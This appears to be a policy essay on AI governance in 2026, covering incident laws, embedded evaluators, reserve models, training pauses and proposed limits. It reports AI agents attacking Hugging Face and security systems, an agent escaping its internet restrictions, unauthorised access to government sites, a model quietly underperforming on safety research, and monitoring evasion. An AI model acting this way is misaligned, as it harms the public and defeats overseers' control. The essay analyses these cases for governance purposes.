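| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

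None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before its staff use a model. California's law is the most useful to whistleblowers, because it protects employees who work on serious safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. But it defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An executive who quietly used a model to gain political influence might never cause harm on that scale.

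The IAPS guide proposes one report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. Developers would write it whenever they started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. The guide covers misuse by insiders as well as misbehaviour by the model, and suggests sending most of the information about insider misuse to regulators in confidence. This is sensible because a public list of weak points would help insiders exploit them, but the public then has to trust the regulator to read the report and act on it.

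The EU's AI Act may have a large gap. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. But an explanatory passage in the Act says that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission probably has a stronger case where a model already on sale was involved, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in the Hugging Face attack, than for a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month. Even if the Commission wins, restricting market access would have little effect on a model that nobody sells, so it would have to rely on fines.

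Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three federal proposals pending in the United States in early December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, most clearly covers internal models. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a company could avoid the requirement by keeping the model internal. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models, though how far that power covers internal use will depend on the final definitions.

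### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While legislators debate, the companies have voluntarily begun to give outside evaluators access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals.

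On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk team. They don't get customers' data, legally privileged material or, usually, details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions within set categories and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may state publicly how much access it actually had.

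OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, intended to be ongoing | Six people for four months | On site for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safeguards across the company | Whether models try to subvert controls in training, tests and internal use | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
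| Access | Similar to an employee's, with set exclusions | Within an agreed scope | Within an agreed scope |

The assessors at OpenAI publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential to the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out its staff's working conditions before the staff started work.

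Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it doesn't provide employee-level access, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. Both points seem right. A six-week review of a company's tests can reveal poor tests, but it can't show who used an unreleased model last month.

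*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects more broadly that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Gyges wrote this before the October terms, which give METR more freedom to publish but no power to stop anything. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no government backing and can rely only on its reputation and the public's attention.

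Funding also complicates evaluators' independence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that it received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, though it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

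Reuters' sources said that one safeguard the companies discussed might involve their employees observing the evaluators at work. This could weaken the whole arrangement, because an engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator about an executive's misuse of a model while a colleague listens.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Outsiders still have to take a lot on trust. When METR assessed how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, it could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

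Anthropic's reason is credible, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That ambiguity makes the redactions matter more, because another competent team might have reached a different conclusion, and nobody outside can check. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

An earlier case shows that redactions can make a company look safer than it is. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, which included real examples of worrying model behaviour and how the company's monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, these examples convinced the reviewers that some risks of sabotage were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended publishing four of the items Anthropic had removed. They still agreed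 that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

Showing a full report to a second reader in confidence could help without exposing trade secrets. The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report, and the company declined. A letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asked for it again, this time in confidence and by 11 December. Politicians who can't interpret training data could appoint someone who can. Alternatively, the evaluator could judge the redactions, as METR (2026) did for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

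The October terms should limit redactions somewhat. For the research assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but now each redaction must fall into a set category. METR's next reports will show whether that makes a difference.

### Judging a claim of restraint

Someone who hears that a developer is holding a model back could ask six questions.

1. When did most staff first get access to the model? Without this date, nobody can tell whether the company has had it for two weeks or a year.
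2. How many people and agents use it, and for what?
3. Does that use include building the next model?
4. Who can lift the restrictions, and can one person do it alone?
5. Do records that the developer can't easily alter, such as computing bills, agree with its answers?
6. Who outside has checked, who chose and paid them, and what could the developer hide from them or remove from their report?

For Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic answered the first question in its own publications and explained which outsiders had access. It said much less about how many staff and agents were using the model, or how much of their work with it went into developing its successors.

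The members of a joint project could ask one another the same questions, and their agreement could specify how to answer them. Each state could station inspectors at the shared data centre and receive its own live copy of the access log. A project with four members could require three to approve any new training run, increase in the model's autonomy or copying of the weights, but let any one member stop the model. A single state could then neither expand the model's use alone nor veto what the other three wanted to start, though it could interrupt a run. The country that hosts the computers could still seize them, so the others would want a way to remotely make the weights unusable.

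Members would also have to check for secret national programmes by tracking large purchases of chips, the electricity use of big data centres and the whereabouts of researchers who know the project's methods. Each should use its own staff to test the shared model for hidden loyalties, since any member might have planted one. Disputes over secrecy would be worse than those between Anthropic and METR, because the inspectors would work for rival states. The members could agree in advance on categories of information that inspectors may not report. A panel from all four states, rather than the state under inspection, could then decide what falls into those categories.

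## Choosing between holding a model back and not training it

Before each larger training run, a developer can decide to train the model and plan to withhold it, postpone the run, or not train the model. Its existing models will remain in every case, so it has to compare the danger that another, stronger model would add with the danger that model would remove. The result of this comparison may differ from run to run.

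### What a model in reserve is good for

Researchers can study a failure only in a model that is capable of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then couldn't deceive people or hack computers to any serious degree, and Amodei compares studying such risks in them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

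OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra partly supports him. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company used the hardest tasks from the same hacking test to build a new one, in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI probably wouldn't have designed this test if a strong model hadn't misbehaved first. But training a stronger model can also introduce new failures. Astra later did worse work on safety research without saying so, which Sol had not done.

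Amodei's argument also applies mainly to models that already exist, and he uses it to argue for a slower pace. A developer that doesn't yet understand its current model has plenty left to study. To justify another training run on research grounds, it should be able to name a question that it can't answer by studying its current models.

Defence is a more practical reason to train stronger models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* describes OpenAI's bet that models good at hacking will help defenders fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. During one test, Astra found two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. However, Project Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. A stronger model would help most if it could also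 write and test patches, and if defenders were allowed to use it. Defence is therefore a good argument for limited access, but it does little to justify training a model that only a few employees can use.

The third reason is that rivals may build the model anyway. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

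Every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all accept it, they all keep training. Amodei thinks a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, but he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A developer that relies on this argument should explain how its unreleased model would make a rival's model less dangerous. Keeping the model in storage would not do this, but the developer might use it to build defences, or publish safety methods that others adopt.

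### What a model in reserve costs

In its January 2025 post, METR treated building a dangerous model as hard to reverse. Even if staff stop using the model, someone can steal the weights until the developer deletes every checkpoint and backup. Few companies would do that, and even if one did, its researchers would still know how to train the model again.

One reply is that a stolen model loses its value quite quickly. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was exceptional in April 2026 but fairly ordinary for a leading model by December, so a thief who took it in December would have gained much less. This is reassuring about abilities that defenders can prepare for, but much less so about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the weapon would be just as deadly if ten other models could help make it.

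Pressure to release the model also grows over time. Investors want revenue and competitors launch products, so managers must repeatedly decide to hold the model back. If there were a 15% chance (an invented figure) each quarter that they released it too early, the chance that they would do so within two years would be 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%.

A company that has decided not to train a model faces similar pressure to start, but giving in takes longer to have an effect. Managers can release a finished model within a day, whereas a large training run takes months and uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors or a government would have some time to notice and object.

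The last drawback is that staff will probably use the model to build its successor. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Testers can use those two weeks to look for problems, but the wait barely delays later models. At the hypothetical company that built four models in 15.5 months, researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait, so the rule would add only about three weeks in total.

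### What builds up during a halt

A training halt has its own weakness, because progress can accumulate unused and then take effect all at once. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

Suppose, as before, that 60% of a company's progress comes from better methods and 40% from more computing. The company trains no large models for a year, but its researchers keep testing ideas on small ones and it keeps buying chips. By the end, it has unused methods worth about seven months of ordinary progress and unused chips worth about five, so it could make up the whole year in one two-month training run. Its safety staff would then have to deal with a single large jump instead of studying several intermediate models.

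The size of the jump depends on what else the company stops. If it also stops buying chips, the jump comes only from the seven months of unused methods. If it moves its researchers to other work as well, it resumes roughly where it left off. Unused methods are also worth stealing. In a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman predicts that if China stole such methods from American companies, the companies would probably abandon their slowdown.

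Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand. In the example, the company never has a stronger model than it would have had without the halt, and for a year that stronger model doesn't exist. The jump may also never happen, because the limits might last or the company might lift them gradually.

Holding models in reserve still leaves open the possibility of a sudden jump in deployed capability. Larsen and colleagues point out that delaying deployment creates an overhang of finished capability. This is the kind of overhang that can be used most quickly, since a company with a strong model in storage can put thousands of copies to work on the day it changes its mind. The possibility of a jump is a good reason to make a halt cover chips and research on methods too, but a poor reason to prefer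 holding models in reserve.

### When a reserve lowers the total risk

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that, if a developer doesn't train its next model, there is a 30% chance over the next five years that other developers' AI causes a catastrophe. Training the model and holding it back adds 4 percentage points to the total risk, through theft, misuse by insiders, loss of control and faster work on the next model. The reserve lowers the total only if it removes more than 4 points of the risk from others:

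4 / 30 ≈ 13%

The model therefore has to prevent more than about 13% of the risk that others create. If it prevents 20%, that risk falls from 30% to 24%, and the reserve's own 4 percentage points bring the total to 28%, slightly better than not training. If it prevents 10%, the total is 31%, which is worse.

The 4 points are the developer's own estimate of how dangerous it is, and it has a strong incentive to guess low. The model would need to prevent only 7% of the risk from others if the figure were 2 points, and 27% if it were 8.

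Other circumstances change more than one input.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Risk from others if the developer doesn't train | Risk the reserve adds | Share of others' risk it must prevent | Share it is likely to prevent | Total risk with the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals a year behind | 30% | 4 points | 13% | 20% | 28% |
| A rival two months behind | 40% | 6 points | 15% | 10% | 42% |
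| Joint project with no rivals | 0% | 3 points | Nothing to prevent | None | 3% |
| Joint project with some secret rivals | 10% | 3 points | 30% | 20% | 11% |

A rival close behind strengthens the case for a reserve in one way, because there is more outside risk to reduce. If nothing else changed, a 40% risk from others would lower the share of that risk the model must prevent to 10%. But the developer would have only two months to turn its lead into defences or safety methods, and would be tempted to cut testing short, so the table raises the added risk to 6 points. The short lead is probably the more realistic case for hacking, given how soon OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview.

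How the rival would react to a halt matters just as much. If the rival also slowed down and the risk from others fell from 30% to 27%, the reserve would have to bring that risk below 23% to be worthwhile. If a more careless rival took the lead and the risk rose to 33%, the reserve would only have to bring it below 29%. People who disagree about whether to train often disagree about this reaction. There is little evidence on it because no leading developer has stopped for long.

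A joint project that includes everyone capable of training such a model can't cite rivals as a reason to train it. It might still want the model for medicine or science, or to learn something that makes later models safer, but it could wait until its security and tests were ready. It would need to be fairly confident that no member had a secret programme. Even a 10% risk from secret rivals doesn't justify the reserve in the table, because the model would have to prevent almost a third of that risk.

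A developer should redo the calculation before every training run, because the first strong model it holds in reserve probably brings most of the benefit. Suppose the first model lowers the risk from others from 30% to 24% and the second lowers it from 24% to 22%, while each model adds 4 percentage points of risk itself. Only the first is worth training. The calculation could therefore favor training this year but not next year, even if the developer's security and rivals haven't changed.

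The calculation counts only catastrophes and leaves out cures and economic growth, which are among Amodei's main reasons for continuing. But those benefits come mostly from people using a model, so they support releasing it more than keeping it in reserve. Some could still come from internal use, as Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis did.

A delay is worthwhile when it lowers total risk. If six weeks of security work would lower the reserve's added risk from 4 points to 3, and rivals' progress in that time would raise the risk they pose by half a point, waiting lowers total risk by half a point.

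### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI first paused work after the Hugging Face attack in July. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let projects resume one at a time under tighter controls. On 7 August it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability, and that it was slowing the model's development and release. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

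OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued so that staff could test the new safeguards. OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining. Altman said no single event had been decisive and that several research findings had shown varying degrees of misalignment, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Pachocki admitted the company had left its monitors out of the July test because it underestimated the model.

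That admission matters for holding models in reserve because a developer has to decide how strongly to guard a model before it fully knows what the model can do, and one of the best-equipped developers in the world guessed too low.

On the day of the August statement, OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later, on 28 August. It said its new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

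OpenAI used the pause to build stronger sandboxes and extend its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. It also moved safety research to the new secure systems first. The main weakness is that OpenAI both wrote the requirements for restarting and decided that it had met them.

OpenAI revealed on 30 November that it had stopped again in September, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, links the pause to a series of incidents. In one, an agent on a training task that involved searching found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached public chatbot services, and users' images leaked. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. TechCrunch asked OpenAI whether the pause was still in force.

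The second pause came within about five weeks of the restart, which suggests the August requirements had not solved the problem. This pause probably didn't stop pretraining for long, if at all. By 22 November OpenAI had results for a new internal model that predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest model on sale.

Anthropic was at first unwilling to follow. In August it said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted it.

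| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | A series of incidents, according to TechCrunch | Time to improve security and alignment |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the largest run for longer | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
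| End | Largest run restarted on 28 August | Not announced | January 2027 at the earliest |

Anthropic's delay is the best timed of the three, because the company is improving its security before the new weights exist. But it already has stronger models that it hasn't released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identifies three unreleased models in charts that Anthropic published on 4 December. They date from August, September and November, and the newest scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best model on sale. If staff use that model to improve training methods during the delay, the January run will start from better methods than the November run would have. Six weeks of research at twice the ordinary pace brings about three months of ordinary progress, so the delay may create a small overhang.

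These cases show that a leading company can stop part of its training for a few weeks and remain among the leaders. They provide little evidence about whether a company would keep to a year-long halt, which would give rivals time to overtake it and investors time to object. Axios noted in August that both companies had slowed some work but neither was stopping.

### Proposals to limit training

If a limit also binds rivals, they pose less risk, and a developer that doesn't train has less reason to fear that someone more careless will take its place. In late 2026, senior people at both companies proposed such limits.

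Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but his plan "does not mean halting model training".

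Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He calls it an early outline, so the limits still need numbers. The evaluators are the most useful part, because someone inside the company has to check that any limit on training is being followed.

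Pachocki's proposal of 22 November is more specific about what to measure. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. One milestone might be a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, since those monitors are becoming less reliable.

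Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. A log-perplexity of 0.70 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, or pieces of text (e^0.70 ≈ 2.0). OpenAI's models would have taken about 11 months to cross this narrow range at the pace the company kept until February 2026, but would take about seven weeks at its pace since then. Developers would therefore have to agree on the limit and its milestone well before anyone got close.

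A limit on loss per token can treat equally good models differently. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, and a limit set between those values would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character would fix this.

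A company could also cheat, for example by training a model never to write the letter Z, as Larsen and colleagues describe. The model could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Pachocki didn't say who would judge whether a company had complied.

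The largest gap in a limit on pretraining loss is that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that, according to OpenAI's published record, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

Anthropic's chief science officer developed this objection in his 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but he sees three drawbacks to the limit, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes in detail. One is that a limit could stop the wrong model, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability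 index. Another drawback is that a company could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability.

Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones helped trigger some recent incidents. Companies could also spend the time looking for better ways to train, as Lorica notes in a summary of the reply, and that would add to the overhang.

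This is a strong argument against capping pretraining alone. It is weaker against what Pachocki wrote, because he also asked for "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues accept that the companies may already have pretrained models good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training. They still support the cap because it would slow progress somewhat and the industry could add other limits later. If faulty practice environments are the main worry, the agreement could also require someone to inspect them before a large reinforcement learning run.

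Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring bears most directly on whether a developer can keep a model safely. But a company can measure a model's final capability only after training it. It can then decide not to use the model or not to start the next run, but it is too late to avoid creating the model. Developers can forecast loss before a run begins, so it is one of the few measures they could use to decide not to start.

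Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offered broader principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they want companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. Better safeguards wouldn't remove that reason to limit capability itself. But they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they don't explain who would enforce the limits. In a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems slightly harsh, given that OpenAI had published its loss data a week earlier, but if a limit rises with the developers' own confidence,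 they could raise it whenever they wanted.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would cap the computing power a company may use to make its models more capable, while still allowing it to do safety work and serve customers. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because wrongly restricting harmless research does less damage than letting a company relabel its main project to avoid the cap. They would mostly ignore projects that use little computing power. The cap would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which answers Kaplan's main objection.

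A threshold for single training runs is easier to write into law, but it can quickly become too high. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it may not cover some of the strongest models in the world. A limit on total computing for capabilities work would be more robust, because a company couldn't avoid it by splitting the work into smaller runs.

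In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published the most far-reaching proposal, a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what they were being used for. People could keep using existing, safe AI systems. The restrictions would last until AI development could continue without the catastrophic risks the treaty is meant to prevent.

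| Proposal | What it limits | Who would enforce it | Can training of stronger models continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The pace of progress, especially AI building AI | Governments, with evaluators inside companies | Yes, more slowly |
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss and other measurements | Not specified | Up to each limit |
| Altman and Brockman | Capability relative to people | Not specified | Yes, as the limits rise |
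| Kaplan | Loss, capability after training, evasion of monitoring and research speed | Anthropic's proposed evaluators could check it | Yes, within the limits |
| Westover and Sheffield | Computing spent on capabilities | A law or voluntary commitments | Yes, with less computing |
| MIRI's treaty | Scale of training, and dangerous research | Participating states | Not above the limit |

Of these, only MIRI's treaty would mostly stop models from being built rather than hold them in reserve. It would also reduce the overhang of unused methods, because it restricts research as well as training. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist and warns that better training methods could weaken it. States that signed it would still have to decide what to do with the strong models that companies already hold, whose weights a thief could still copy after the treaty took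 effect.

Stein-Perlman notes in the same comment that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. This is a problem for all the proposals with conditions for continuing. A developer or a group of states might wait indefinitely for proof, or accept weak evidence and make a large jump too soon. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce the danger of a large jump. For example, if each step allowed about two months of ordinary progress, testers could study the resulting model before anyone used the rest of the accumulated methods and chips.
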